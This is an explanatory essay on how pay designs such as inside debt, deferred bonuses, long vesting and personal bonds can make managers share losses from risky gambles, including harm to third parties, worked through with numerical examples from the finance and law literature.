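# Inside debt, deferred pay and personal bonds: can pay make decision-makers share catastrophic losses?

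## Why managers gamble with other people's losses, and four pay designs meant to stop it

A company raises money mainly by borrowing or by selling shares. Borrowing creates debt, a promise to pay the lender a fixed sum by a fixed date. Shares, also called equity, promise no particular sum. Shareholders own whatever remains after the company has paid everyone it owes. If the company is worth less than its debts, shareholders get nothing, but they do not have to cover the shortfall. This protection, called limited liability, means they can lose no more than they invested.

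Bebchuk (2012), a Harvard law professor, told a US Senate subcommittee that shares and share options are the main component of modern executive pay. The idea is that a manager who owns part of the company will look after it. But when losses exceed the shareholders' stake, the excess falls on someone else, such as a lender, a government that has guaranteed the lender, or a bystander. A manager who holds shares then has a reason to take more risk, because shareholders receive the gains but bear only part of the losses. Economists call this risk-shifting.

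Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways of paying managers so that they lose something when other people do. Four designs recur: debt-like claims on the firm, deferred bonuses that the firm can cut, shares that vest over a long period, and personal bonds. The designs differ a good deal in whose losses the manager shares.

### A gamble that destroys value and still pays

Suppose a firm is worth 100 and owes 80, so its shareholders' claim is worth 20. The manager can leave things as they are or take a gamble that makes the firm worth 130 or 50, with equal chance.

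| | Whole firm | Creditors | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gamble succeeds | 130 | 80 | 50 |
| Gamble fails | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 90 | 65 | 25 |

The gamble destroys 10 of value on average, so nobody who owned the whole firm outright would take it. But it raises the shareholders' expected claim from 20 to 25 and cuts the creditors' from 80 to 65. The shareholders gain 5 because the 15 transferred from the creditors exceeds the 10 of lost value. In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, the paper on which much of this literature builds, Jensen and Meckling (1976) showed more generally that shareholders profit from a wasteful project whenever the transfer from creditors exceeds the fall in the firm's total value.

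With these odds, the gamble benefits shareholders only if the firm owes more than 70. If it owed 40 instead of 80, they would start with 60 and could expect only 50 from the gamble, so they would turn it down. Because high debt encourages gambling, Jensen and Meckling thought that no one would lend $100,000,000 to an entrepreneur who had put in $10,000. They compared the entrepreneur's position to playing poker with borrowed money, with one's own liability limited to a very small stake.

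They also explained why risk itself is valuable to shareholders. A call option is a right to buy something at a fixed price, which the holder can ignore if the thing is worth less than that. Shareholders in an indebted firm hold something very similar, because they can in effect buy the firm from its creditors for 80 or walk away. Wider swings in the firm's value make that right more valuable, because the holder gains more when the value rises but can still walk away when it falls.

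A manager paid in options on the shares holds an option on an option. Suppose the manager can buy the shares at today's value of 20. The manager makes nothing if the firm doesn't gamble or if the gamble fails, but makes 30 if it succeeds and the shares rise to 50, so the expected gain from gambling is 15. Options can also tempt a manager into gambles that shareholders would refuse. If the good outcome were 110 instead of 130, gambling would reduce the shareholders' expected claim from 20 to 15, but the manager would still make 10 half the time.

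(Options do have a defence. Jensen and Meckling noted a common complaint that managers of large public companies were too timid for their shareholders' good, and they saw options, a claim on the best outcomes only, as one cure. A pay package can err in either direction.)

Banks are the extreme case, since they run on borrowed money by design. Bebchuk (2009) gave a House committee an example with several layers of debt. A bank has $100 of assets, funded by $90 from depositors, $4 from the bank's bondholders and $6 of equity. A holding company owns that equity but has borrowed $2 from its own bondholders, so its shareholders have $4. The manager holds some of the holding company's shares. A loss of 4 per cent on the bank's assets wipes those shares out. Any further loss costs the manager nothing, while the gains have no ceiling.

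### Creditors can protect themselves, and strangers mostly cannot

Jensen and Meckling thought creditors would see the gamble coming. A lender who expects it will pay only 65 for the firm's promise of 80, which leaves the owner with 65 in cash and shares worth 25, or 90 in all instead of 100. Because the owner has paid for the waste in advance, the owner has a selfish reason to offer lenders some assurance against gambling. Lenders can also write conditions into the loan, such as limits on dividends or further borrowing. But managers make decisions continuously, and a contract that ruled out every risky one would more or less require the lenders to run the firm. A borrower's reputation helps too, though less as a manager nears the end of a career and has fewer future loans to worry about.

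The price of borrowing restrains a borrower's risk-taking only when the lender stands to lose money. A depositor with a government guarantee has little reason to study the bank's risks, because the government bears the loss. This restraint is weaker still for third-party harm, meaning loss to people who have no contract with the firm and no share in its value. Those people have no chance to charge the firm for the risk it imposes on them.

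If the failed gamble in the example also does 500 of damage to such people, here the firm's neighbours, its expected value counting their losses is minus 160. The shareholders' expected claim is still 25, because their shares were already worthless in the bad outcome and cannot fall further. The neighbours can sue, but the firm has only 50 left, which its creditors also want. If the two groups rank equally, the creditors recover about 7 of their 80 and the neighbours about 43 of their 500.

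Lawyers call a party in the firm's position judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for the harm it causes because the harm exceeds its wealth. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it did $30,000 of harm, since that is all a court can take. Such a person will take up dangerous activities too readily and take too little care while pursuing them.

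Suppose, using made-up odds, that a $2,000 precaution cuts the chance of Shavell's accident from 10 to 5 per cent. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying for society. But a person with only $30,000 to lose saves just 5 per cent of that, or $1,500, and so won't buy it. Shavell also gives a larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

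The legal rule also affects how much care people take. Shavell found that under strict liability, where injurers pay for whatever harm they cause, care rises with the injurer's wealth and is zero for the poorest. Under a negligence rule, injurers who took proper care owe nothing, which gives them a stronger reason to take it, and they take full care even when their assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm. Similarly, a pay penalty that a careful manager can escape altogether may change conduct more than an equal penalty that follows every bad outcome, provided that someone can tell whether the manager was careful.

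Shavell found a defect in each available remedy. Compulsory insurance makes the injurer pay a premium that reflects the whole expected harm, but it can weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the injurer is. Safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows. The threat of prison deters people who have no money to lose, but prison is expensive for society. Courts can also extend liability to other parties who have assets and some control over the injurer. The pay designs resemble this last remedy, but they place liability on the people who make the firm's decisions. These managers have plenty of control, but their assets are small relative to the harm a large firm can do.

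Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applied Shavell's problem to developers of advanced AI. He cited estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. He argued that no single AI firm could pay for a catastrophe on that scale, so its liability is effectively limited to what it can pay, and victims bear the rest.

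### Four ways to give the manager something to lose

Inside debt is a fixed sum the firm owes its manager later, such as an unfunded pension (one for which the firm has set no money aside). The manager loses some or all of it if the firm fails. It makes the manager a creditor, who would share in the fall from 80 to 65 in the gamble above. Jensen and Meckling discussed the idea only briefly, after a colleague asked why their analysis left out debt held by managers. Researchers then neglected it for decades, partly because companies disclosed so little. *Inside Debt* (Small, 2010), a post on work by the finance scholars Alex Edmans and Qi Liu, reports that American disclosure rules of 2007 revealed large holdings of pensions and deferred pay, in some cases worth more than the chief executive's equity. A firm can also create such claims on purpose. Bebchuk suggested to the Senate that banks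 pay bonuses as subordinated debt, which is repaid after other debt if the bank fails, or tie pay to a basket of the bank's bonds, preferred shares and common shares.

Deferred bonuses address a different problem, which is that managers share in gains but not in losses. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, points out that executives receive large bonuses in good times and small or no bonuses in bad times, but never negative ones. Deferral means paying an earned award only after a set number of years. The firm can then cut the award before paying it, a step known as malus, if the profits behind it turn out to be illusory. Clawback is the harsher step of taking back pay that the employee has already received. A bonus bank is a running account that holds a manager's bonuses, pays out a fraction each year and is debited for bad results. Suppose a trader earns a bonus of 90 and the account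 pays out a third at once. If the profits reverse the next year, the firm debits the remaining 60 and the trader keeps 30, compared with all 90 under an ordinary bonus plan. Recovering the 30 would take a clawback, and the trader may have spent it. Bebchuk would make such cuts even when the original accounts were proper, arguing that nobody should keep a reward for profits that soon disappear.

Long vesting pays managers in shares but makes them wait. Vesting is the point at which an award becomes the employee's own, usually after a period of service. A common form is the restricted stock unit, a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met. Some reformers wanted executives to hold their shares until retirement, but Bebchuk objected that this rewards the most successful ones for leaving, since they can't sell until they do. He would let shares vest on the normal schedule and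 then block their sale for a fixed period, releasing, say, a fifth in each of the next five years. He would also forbid hedging, because an executive who buys the right to sell at today's price is protected if the price later falls. A longer wait alone still leaves the manager with only a shareholder's claim, but a firm can add conditions other than the share price, so that an award lapses after a serious safety failure, for example.

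A personal bond is wealth that a decision-maker puts up in advance and forfeits if a stated harm occurs. Unlike the other designs, it can use money the manager already had, and nobody has to recover that money after a disaster because someone else already holds it. The stated harm can also be harm to strangers. Setting the size of a bond is difficult because it has to be large enough to change a decision and small enough for someone to post. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, raised a similar objection to rules that admit only wealthy parties to a dangerous activity, which can exclude people with few assets whom society would want to take part. In his earlier paper, Shavell imagined a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is about $100,000 because an accident is so unlikely. A rule that every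 operator must own $2 million would exclude some who would gladly pay the $100,000.

| Design | What is at stake | What triggers the loss | Who decides | How long the stake lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside debt | Pension or other fixed sum owed by the firm | The firm cannot pay its debts | Bankruptcy court, following the ranking of claims | Until the firm pays, often well into retirement |
| Deferred bonus or bonus bank | Bonuses earned but not yet paid; with clawback, paid ones too | Reversed profits, misconduct or another stated event | The firm's board, sometimes under a regulator's rules | Usually several years |
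| Long vesting | Shares not yet delivered or not yet free for sale | A fall in the share price, or a missed condition | The market for the price, the board for any condition | A fixed period after the grant or after vesting |
| Personal bond | The manager's own wealth | A harm named in advance | A court, regulator or arbitrator named in the terms | As long as the terms provide |

### Whose losses the manager feels

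In his Senate testimony, Bebchuk separated two problems that public argument about pay tends to confuse. The first is that executives can cash out on good short-term results before the bad long-term ones arrive, leaving even their own shareholders with the losses. Deferral and long vesting address this timing problem. The second is that shareholders gain from the gamble that moves 15 from the creditors, so executives would still have reason to take it even if they held their shares for decades. Bebchuk and Spamann (2010) argued in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* that tying bankers more closely to their shareholders may stop risks that are excessive even for shareholders, but not risks that serve shareholders at society's expense.

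Inside debt also exposes the manager to losses that fall on creditors. But once the firm's assets are gone, so is the pension, and the manager loses the same amount whether the neighbours have lost 500 or 50,000. To make the manager share the neighbours' losses, a design needs a trigger that refers to those losses. A bond can have one, and so can a deferred bonus or a vesting condition if the firm writes it that way. Even then, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to a decision and act before the money is released, and the manager loses at most the amount set aside. It therefore matters whose losses each design would make a manager feel (the shareholders', the creditors' or the neighbours') and how large a part of them.

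## Theory of paying managers in debt

One way to stop a manager from enriching shareholders at the creditors' expense is to make the manager a creditor too. Jensen and Meckling, in a short passage, imagined a manager who signs a contract to hold the same fraction of the firm's debt as of its shares. A decision that moves value from creditors to shareholders then takes as much from the manager's debt as it adds to the manager's shares, so the manager has no reason to make it.

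Equal fractions are more than some gambles require. The even-odds gamble on the firm worth 100 and owing 80 raised the shareholders' expected claim by 5 and cut the creditors' by 15. A manager who holds a fraction e of the shares and a fraction d of the debt therefore gains 5e and loses 15d, and refuses the gamble if

d/e > 5/15 = 1/3.

For any gamble of this kind, the threshold is the shareholders' gain divided by the creditors' loss. (This assumes that the manager cares only about average pay. A manager who dislikes risk will usually need less debt.)

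The manager's relative debt ratio, d/e, compares the manager's mix of debt and equity with the firm's. This firm has four dollars of debt for every dollar of equity, so a manager with shares worth $2 million would need a pension of $8 million to match its mix. But a pension of about $2.7 million is enough to make this gamble unattractive.

A manager who owns equal fractions of the firm's debt and equity in effect owns that fraction of the whole firm, and so accepts gambles that raise its total value and refuses those that lower it. A manager who owns a larger fraction of the debt than of the equity becomes too cautious. Suppose the gamble's good outcome were 160 instead of 130. The gamble would then raise the firm's expected value from 100 to 105, with shareholders gaining 20 and creditors losing 15. A manager with equal fractions would take it, but one whose fraction of the debt was twice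 their fraction of the equity would refuse. Jensen and Meckling also predicted that such a manager would make the firm's value less variable, which would transfer wealth from shareholders to creditors.

Jensen and Meckling also wondered why large companies didn't seem to use such contracts. They guessed that an ordinary wage contract already works partly like debt. A manager expects years of future wages, and creditors who take over a bankrupt firm may be able to end those wages by dismissing the manager. Jensen and Meckling couldn't say how much debt a wage contract was equivalent to, so the equal-fractions rule is hard to apply exactly.

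Researchers returned to the subject when they examined pensions. Sundaram and Yermack (2005), in *Pay Me Later*, reported that most chief executives had a balance of debt-like and share-like incentives, and that the balance shifted towards debt as they aged. Companies were already using this form of pay, so theorists now had to explain it.

### Why debt can beat a bonus for staying solvent

Earlier theorists had proposed paying managers a bonus or salary only if the firm stays solvent. Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, argued that paying them in debt works better because the debt's value depends on both whether the firm goes bankrupt and how much is left if it does.

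The difference between a solvency bonus and a pension owed as debt matters most when a firm is already failing. For example, a firm might be worth 60 and owe 80. The manager can close it and hand the 60 to creditors, or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of leaving the firm worth 100 and a 90 per cent chance of leaving it worth 20. The gamble would cut the creditors' expected recovery from 60 to 26. A manager with a bonus of 8, paid only if the firm is solvent, gets nothing from closing the firm and has a 10 per cent chance of the bonus from gambling, so gambles. If the manager instead has a pension of 8 that is part of the 80 owed and ranks equally with the other debts, closing the firm pays the manager 6 and gambling pays 2.6 on average, so the manager closes it.

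Edmans and Liu also explained why equal fractions are usually inefficient. Jensen and Meckling's rule covers a manager's choice among gambles, but shareholders also want the manager to work hard. If hard work raises the healthy firm's value from 100 to 110, creditors still get their 80 and shareholders get the whole 10, so pay in debt doesn't reward that work. Edmans and Liu therefore concluded that a manager should usually hold a larger fraction of the equity than of the debt.

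That tilt gets more effort from the manager, but it also leads the manager to accept some gambles that destroy value. A manager with a ratio of one half still refuses the original gamble, whose threshold is a third. But if the good outcome were 140, the gamble would give shareholders 10 and cost creditors 15, and the threshold would be two thirds. The same manager would then accept it, although it would destroy 5 of value on average.

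The argument reverses when bankruptcy is likely, or when effort mainly increases what the firm would fetch if it failed. In the firm worth 60, work that raises its value to 70 benefits only the creditors, and a manager who holds debt shares in the gain. Edmans and Liu found that extra debt can then both improve effort and reduce gambling. Zhao's *Inside debt and managerial risk taking* reached a similar result for a highly skilled manager, whose work might revive a bankrupt firm. Inside debt rewards that work in proportion to the value it saves, whereas a fixed wage may give the manager no reason to do it.

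### When the losses fall outside the firm

So far the creditors have suffered all the losses that the shareholders escaped. The next gamble gives the firm a 99 per cent chance of reaching 130 and a 1 per cent chance of falling to 0, in which case the firm also does 10,000 of harm to outsiders.

The shareholders' expected claim rises from 20 to 49.5, a gain of 29.5. The creditors' expected claim falls from 80 to 79.2, a loss of 0.8. The manager refuses the gamble if d/e exceeds 29.5/0.8, or about 37. Outsiders lose 100 on average, so shareholders, creditors and outsiders together lose an average of 71.3.

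No firm is likely to arrange a ratio of 37, because a manager with $2 million of shares would need a pension of about $295 million. Even a manager who held all the firm's debt would take the gamble if he also held 3 per cent of the shares. Holding equal fractions of the debt and shares wouldn't deter him either. Someone who owned all the debt and shares would be judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, and would accept the gamble because he would gain 28.7 on average.

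A ratio of 37 would be a poor safeguard even if a firm could arrange it, because the calculation does not include the harm to outsiders. A manager above the threshold would refuse a harmless project with the same payoffs, although it would be worth 28.7 to the firm, and a manager just below it would accept the gamble whether the possible harm was 10,000 or ten million.

Inside debt does reflect some third-party harm when the failed firm still has assets for victims to claim. In the earlier version of the even-odds gamble, failure also did 500 of harm to neighbours, who ranked equally with the creditors and took most of the remaining 50. Their claim makes failure worse for creditors and so lowers the ratio needed.

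| Gamble | Shareholders' expected gain | Creditors' expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Ratio d/e above which the manager refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of 130 or 50 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The same, with 500 of harm on failure | 5 | 36.6 | 228 | 0.14 |
| The same, with 50,000 of harm on failure | 5 | 40.0 | 24,975 | 0.13 |
| 99% chance of 130, 1% chance of 0 with 10,000 of harm | 29.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 37 |

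Making the harm a hundred times larger lowers the threshold only from 0.14 to 0.13, because the creditors were already recovering very little. Inside debt protects creditors, but it protects outsiders only to the extent that harm to them reduces the firm's value.

### Tying pay to the price of default insurance

A manager can share the creditors' losses without holding any debt. In *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking*, Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2010) proposed linking part of a bank chief's pay to the price of a credit default swap (CDS) on the bank, which is insurance against its default. The buyer pays a regular fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the bank defaults. The spread rises when traders think that default has become more likely or that creditors would recover less, and the chief's pay would then fall.

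In their model, a bank's investments can turn out well, middling or badly, and the bank defaults only if they turn out badly. The chief executive chooses q, the chance of the good result and also of the bad one, so a higher q makes both extremes more likely. If lenders could see q, they would charge more interest for a higher one, and shareholders would want to keep it moderate. But lenders have to guess q, and once they have set the interest rate, extra risk no longer raises the bank's borrowing cost, so the bank takes too much. As in Jensen and Meckling's account, lenders expect this and charge for it, so shareholders would gain if the bank could commit to taking less risk.

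The proposed contract has a fixed wage and two variable parts:

pay = wage + a × (share price) + b × (benchmark spread − the bank's spread)

Bolton and colleagues showed that the manager chooses the right level of risk if b/a = 1 + R, where R is the interest rate that the bank would promise its lenders at that level of risk. The spread measures the expected loss on each dollar of promised repayment, and the bank has promised 1 + R for each dollar it borrowed, so multiplying the two gives the creditors' expected loss in dollars. The manager then gives equal weight to the shareholders' gain and the creditors' loss, as under Jensen and Meckling's equal fractions of debt and equity.

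The main advantage of tying pay to the spread, rather than using a pension, is that the spread is a single market price. A bank's debts differ in length, rank and conditions, so someone would have to choose which debt to give the manager and then value it. Employees who receive debt may also owe tax on it before they can sell any of it. People value later pay less than immediate pay, so a firm that defers pay has to promise more of it. Bolton and colleagues' contract avoids this because it doesn't depend on a delay.

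Mehran (2011), in *Designing Executive Compensation to Curb Bank Risk Taking*, suggested setting bonus money aside and then paying out more if the bank's spread was below the average bank's and less if it was above. But if all banks take the same risk, their spreads can rise together without any bonus falling. Bolton and colleagues argued that their approach would have stopped the large bonuses that banks set out to pay in 2008 and 2009, since the average spread of 18 large American institutions rose from about 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points in the year to mid-2008. A comparison with the average would have cut bonuses only at banks with above-average spreads. Bolton and colleagues also considered a fixed benchmark, such as the spread at the desired level of risk, which avoids this problem.

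Traders can also be late. Bolton and colleagues acknowledged that the market value of these institutions' equity began falling relative to their assets in the last quarter of 2006, but their spreads didn't respond until the second quarter of 2007.

Shareholders may not want such a contract. After the bank has borrowed, they could secretly offer the manager a new one that rewards risk, and lenders who foresee this will ignore the original. Bolton and colleagues thought that compulsory disclosure of pay would largely solve this problem, but that deposit insurance creates a harder one. In their model, the insurer charges a premium that covers its expected losses, but sets it before the manager chooses how much risk to take. Extra risk doesn't raise the premium, so shareholders want more of it than is good for society, even if they can bind themselves to a pay contract.

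Overly trusting lenders create a similar conflict. They charge too little interest, and shareholders gain part of what the lenders lose. The bank takes less risk with these lenders than with suspicious ones, because owing less interest makes default less tempting. In the journal version, Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2015) pointed instead to rare, severe risks that others cannot observe. They concluded that regulators would need to help put the contracts into effect.

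Expected bailouts make the price of insuring debt a weaker measure of risk. Suppose creditors facing the gamble between 130 and 50 believe that the government will cover nine tenths of any shortfall. Their expected loss drops from 15 to 1.5, and the price of insuring against it falls too, although the gamble is as wasteful as before. A contract that used the old weights would deduct only a tenth as much from the manager's pay. Mehran warned that government guarantees can keep a bank's share price from reflecting its risk and may also distort other market measures. McWatters and Troske (2011), members of the panel that Congress created to oversee the American bank rescue, argued that shareholders and executives both favour pay that rewards risky projects once the government guarantees creditors against loss.

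An actual pension could work better than the CDS contract in this case, depending on the terms of the rescue. If the government protects other lenders but lets the manager's pension go unpaid, the manager still bears the full loss from the gamble. If it rescues the pension too, the threshold for d/e rises from one third to more than three.

### Pensions that are too safe, or too much like shares

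A pension discourages a manager from gambling only if the manager could lose it. Colonnello, Curatola and Hoang (2014), in *Executive Compensation Structure and Credit Spreads*, modelled this with a number θ (theta) that measures how safe the manager's inside debt is. If a bankrupt firm falls short of the solvency threshold by s, the manager recovers the fraction θ/(θ + s) of the inside debt. With a shortfall of 30, the manager recovers a quarter if θ is 10 and three quarters if θ is 90.

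The manager's claim may be safe because the firm has put the money in a trust that creditors can't touch, or, in practice, because a powerful manager can divert cash to recover it at the creditors' expense. Colonnello and colleagues found that inside debt lowers credit spreads only when it is unsecured, and that the effect weakens or reverses as the claim becomes safer. In the 100/80 firm, an arrangement that spared the manager half of any loss on the pension would raise the required ratio from a third to two thirds.

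In the model, unsecured inside debt makes a manager take less risk in bad times but more in good times. A manager without it aims either to finish above the solvency line or to lose everything. A manager with it keeps the firm exactly at the line across a range of middling conditions and lets it fail only if conditions get much worse, which makes default less likely.

Credit spreads also depend on the rest of the pay package. Adding shares raises spreads when the manager has a large unsecured pension, perhaps because the shares reduce the caution that the pension produced. With a small or secure pension, the effect weakens or reverses. A larger fixed salary goes with higher spreads, since the manager in the model receives it whatever happens. The results are limited because the manager chooses only how widely the firm's value swings and cannot raise its average through effort. Colonnello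 and colleagues also admitted that their assumption of fairly mild risk aversion may exclude the behaviour of very cautious managers.

Real retirement pay often lacks the features that the theory needs. Jackson and Honigsberg (2014) examined the contracts of thousands of executives and found that a large proportion tied their retirement payouts to the company's share price and received most of the money immediately after leaving. A payout linked to the share price rises when a gamble succeeds, just as the manager's shares do, and a manager who is paid on leaving has little reason to worry about a failure a few years later. The pension total in a company's accounts can therefore overstate how much debt its manager holds.

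### Objections to adding more incentives

Alces and Galle (2012), in *The False Promise of Risk-Reducing Incentive Pay*, rejected the approach more broadly. They argued that inside debt creates costs that a firm could avoid by using other governance tools, and that it sometimes fails to move managers in the direction investors want.

Lenders can also limit risk-taking by restricting what a borrower does, although Jensen and Meckling pointed out that no contract can cover every decision. They also suggested attaching warrants to risky loans. A warrant is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price, so lenders who hold warrants share in the gains from a successful gamble, leaving less for shareholders. Another approach is to limit the manager's own gains. *Risk choices and compensation design*, a theoretical paper on rare disasters, finds that options often restrain managers better than shares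 do, especially in arrangements resembling a collar, which limits both the holder's gains and losses. Designing these arrangements appears to require a lot of information.

Capping gains can even deter the 99-to-1 gamble. If the manager's shares pay nothing for a rise in the equity above 20, the manager gains no money from success but still loses some from failure, and so refuses the gamble. The cap deters the gamble whatever happens to outsiders, but it also removes the reward for making the firm more valuable.

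A second complaint is that debt pay goes out of date. Alces and Galle noted that pension obligations are difficult to reverse and can outlast the borrowing that justified them. Suppose a manager holds 1 per cent of the debt and 1 per cent of the shares in the 100/80 firm. The firm sells new shares worth 60 and uses the money to repay 60 of its other debt. The manager's pension of 0.8 is now 4 per cent of the remaining debt, while the old shares, still worth 0.2, are 0.25 per cent of the equity. The ratio of the manager's share of the debt to their share of the equity has risen from 1 to 16, and the manager will refuse many projects that would make the firm more valuable. Creditors also differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so it may be unclear whose interests the manager is supposed to share. A bonus linked to the CDS spread answers part of this complaint, because the firm can reset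 the weights each year, which it can't easily do with a pension.

Alces and Galle doubted most that managers work out the effect of every decision on their salary, shares, options and pension, as these models assume. They used behavioural economics to argue that people can't keep balancing so many financial consequences, and that complicated pay may push managers into mental shortcuts that make all their decisions worse. Each adjustment to keep the incentives in line makes the pay more complicated. This seems a strong objection to fine-tuned contracts, including one whose weights depend on the interest rate at an ideal level of risk. It is weaker against a plain unsecured pension, because a manager can understand without a formula that the pension may disappear if the firm fails, and any ratio above a third is enough in the original gamble.

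Alces and Galle also looked at which firms use inside debt. If it were an efficient way to protect creditors, firms that borrow more should use more of it. They found relatively little evidence of that pattern and considerable evidence that managers' power, old obligations and the make-up of the board affect its use. Boards with more independent directors used more inside debt, which Alces and Galle attributed to the directors' own preference for caution. Edmans and Liu disagreed, claiming in the post Small published that firms do use inside debt where their theory recommends it.

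For banks, Bolton and colleagues' model is a good reply to Alces and Galle. Shareholders who profit from deposit insurance or an expected rescue would avoid a contract because it restrained risk, so their failure to adopt one is weak evidence about its effect on managers. At ordinary companies, lenders charge for risk and shareholders would gain from a believable promise of caution, so the weak link between borrowing and inside debt is stronger support for Alces and Galle there.

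## Theory of deferred bonuses, long vesting and personal bonds

A bond or a deferred bonus can cover harm to strangers, which inside debt mostly does not. But it is hard to make the stake large enough and hold it long enough.

Much of the theory comes from economists' work on corrupt officials. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed two ways to keep law enforcers honest: make them partners of the victims in claiming compensation, or monitor them and pay them enough that honest work is worth more than a bribe. Suppose someone offers an inspector a $10,000 bribe, and taking it brings a 20 per cent chance of losing the job. The inspector refuses if the job is worth at least $50,000 more than the next best one, because the expected loss from taking the bribe is then at least $10,000.

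Wages that high are expensive, but Becker and Stigler showed that the government can recoup the money by charging recruits an entrance fee. An inspector who pays $50,000 to join and earns it back in later wages has in effect posted a bond. An inspector who is dismissed loses whatever part of the $50,000 has not yet been earned back.

### How large the bond has to be

Taking a bribe is an offence whatever follows, whereas a manager's reckless decision may never hurt anyone. Suppose the decision brings the manager a private gain G today and raises the chance of harm by Δp. If the harm occurs, there is a chance q that someone traces it to the manager before the manager gets the bond back. The bond is B, and the discount factor δ converts a loss at that later date into its value today. The decision then costs the manager Δp × q × δ × B on average, and the bond deters it if

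Δp × q × δ × B ≥ G

As an illustration, take a gain of $1m, an added chance of harm of 1 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of tracing it. If the loss comes after five years and the manager discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, δ is about 0.62 and the bond must be about $322m. If it comes after twenty years, the bond must be about $1.35bn. (The figures are invented, and they assume a manager who cares only about average outcomes. Someone who dreads ruin would need a smaller bond.)

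These sums are smaller if the bond earns interest that the manager would also forfeit. At 4 per cent a year, the opening deposit falls to about $265m for five years and $614m for twenty. Doubling the chance of tracing the harm halves the bond. A smaller reward for recklessness also reduces it, but a manager who stands to gain $100,000 instead of $1m still needs a bond of $32m, which is more than most managers own.

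A bond that is forfeited after every bad outcome is also expensive, even when it makes the manager careful. Suppose a careful manager still has a 2 per cent chance of causing the harm. With $322m at stake, the manager's expected loss is $2m in present value, and they will want at least that much extra pay for posting the bond. A tribunal that could recognise careful conduct and return the money would remove this cost, much as Shavell's negligence rule frees a careful injurer from liability.

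### A bonus bank and its missing debts

Few people can post a bond of hundreds of millions of dollars, so firms more often build up a manager's stake by holding back pay. For example, a firm could set up a bonus bank that pays out a third of its balance each year. It might credit the manager with 9 in each of two good years, then deduct 12 when earlier profits turn out to be false.

| Year | Credit or charge | Balance before payment | Payment to the manager | Balance carried forward |
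|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | +9 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | −12 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The manager's results over the three years add up to 6, but the manager has received 8, so the account shows a debt of 2, which disappears if the manager resigns. A manager who stays and earns 9 in the fourth year takes home a third of 7, or about 2.3, while a new employer with the same scheme would pay a third of 9, or 3.

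A negative balance also revives the temptation that limited liability gives shareholders. Suppose the manager can take a gamble that adds 8 to the account or subtracts 12, with equal chance, and will resign if the balance ends below zero. With 10 in the account, the gamble leaves the manager 18 or nothing, which is 9 on average, so the manager declines. With −2 in the account, it leaves 6 or nothing, and the manager accepts. (This ignores the years it takes to pay the balance out.)

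The payout rate determines how large the account grows. If 9 is credited each year, an account that pays out a third of its balance each year settles at 18 after each payment, or two years' bonuses. One that pays out a fifth settles at four years' bonuses. A trader who earns bonuses of $5m a year would end up with $10m or $20m at stake.

A $10m stake is more than enough to deter some kinds of misconduct. Suppose the trader would gain $1m from a position with an added 25 per cent chance of collapsing after two years, and the firm's own accounts would certainly reveal the loss. The trader would then need a stake of about $4.8m to meet the condition. But $10m is far too little to deter the 1 per cent risk in the earlier illustration. Bonus banks are therefore better suited to losses that are fairly common and soon visible than to catastrophes, which are usually rare and slow to emerge.

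### What waiting reveals and what it costs

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) showed in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* why a regulator that requires long deferral of pay can make a bank less careful, even though a longer wait gives bad results more time to appear.

In their model, a bank manager decides once how much effort to put into managing risk, and shareholders can't observe that effort. More effort lowers the bank's chance of failing at every later date. A carelessly run bank can look as healthy as a careful one for years, so the only evidence of care is that the bank hasn't failed yet. Shareholders therefore promise a bonus that the manager receives only if the bank survives to a chosen date. Shareholders want some care, but less than society does, because lenders who expect a government bailout charge the bank too little for its risks.

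An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a careful bank has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. After one year, 99 per cent of careful banks and 95 per cent of careless ones survive, so survival is weak evidence of care. After ten years the figures are about 90 and 60 per cent, so survival is better evidence. But managers in the model discount future money more heavily than shareholders do. Suppose that being careful costs a manager $1m, and that the manager discounts at 20 per cent a year and shareholders at 4 per cent. The table gives the smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile for the manager.

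| Years until the bonus | Bonus promised ($m) | Value today to a careful manager ($m) | Cost today to shareholders ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 28.6 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 20.3 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 38.8 | 2.2 | 18.5 |

Delaying the bonus saves shareholders money at first, because better evidence lets them offer a smaller one. After about six years, the manager's impatience outweighs the benefit of extra evidence. If a regulator moved the six-year bonus to year ten and nothing else changed, taking care would raise the manager's expected pay by only about $0.7m in today's money. This is less than the $1m that care costs the manager, so the manager would stop taking it.

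Shareholders can, however, respond to a compulsory wait for bonuses by rewriting the contract. Hoffmann and colleagues treated the wait as a kind of tax on shareholders. It makes some levels of care more expensive for them to obtain, so they move towards the levels it taxes least. Whether that means more or less care depends partly on the manager's outside option, the value of the best job available elsewhere.

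Suppose a manager won't accept a package worth less than $8.6m. Shareholders could keep the six-year bonus and add $4.0m of salary, at a total cost of $14.8m, but paying the whole package as a three-year bonus costs only $13.2m. What the manager could earn elsewhere now fixes the value of the package, so shareholders who want more care have to make the same value depend on stronger evidence, which means waiting longer. If they would wait three years for ordinary care and four for greater care, a compulsory four-year wait raises the cost of ordinary care but not the cost of greater care, so they choose greater care.

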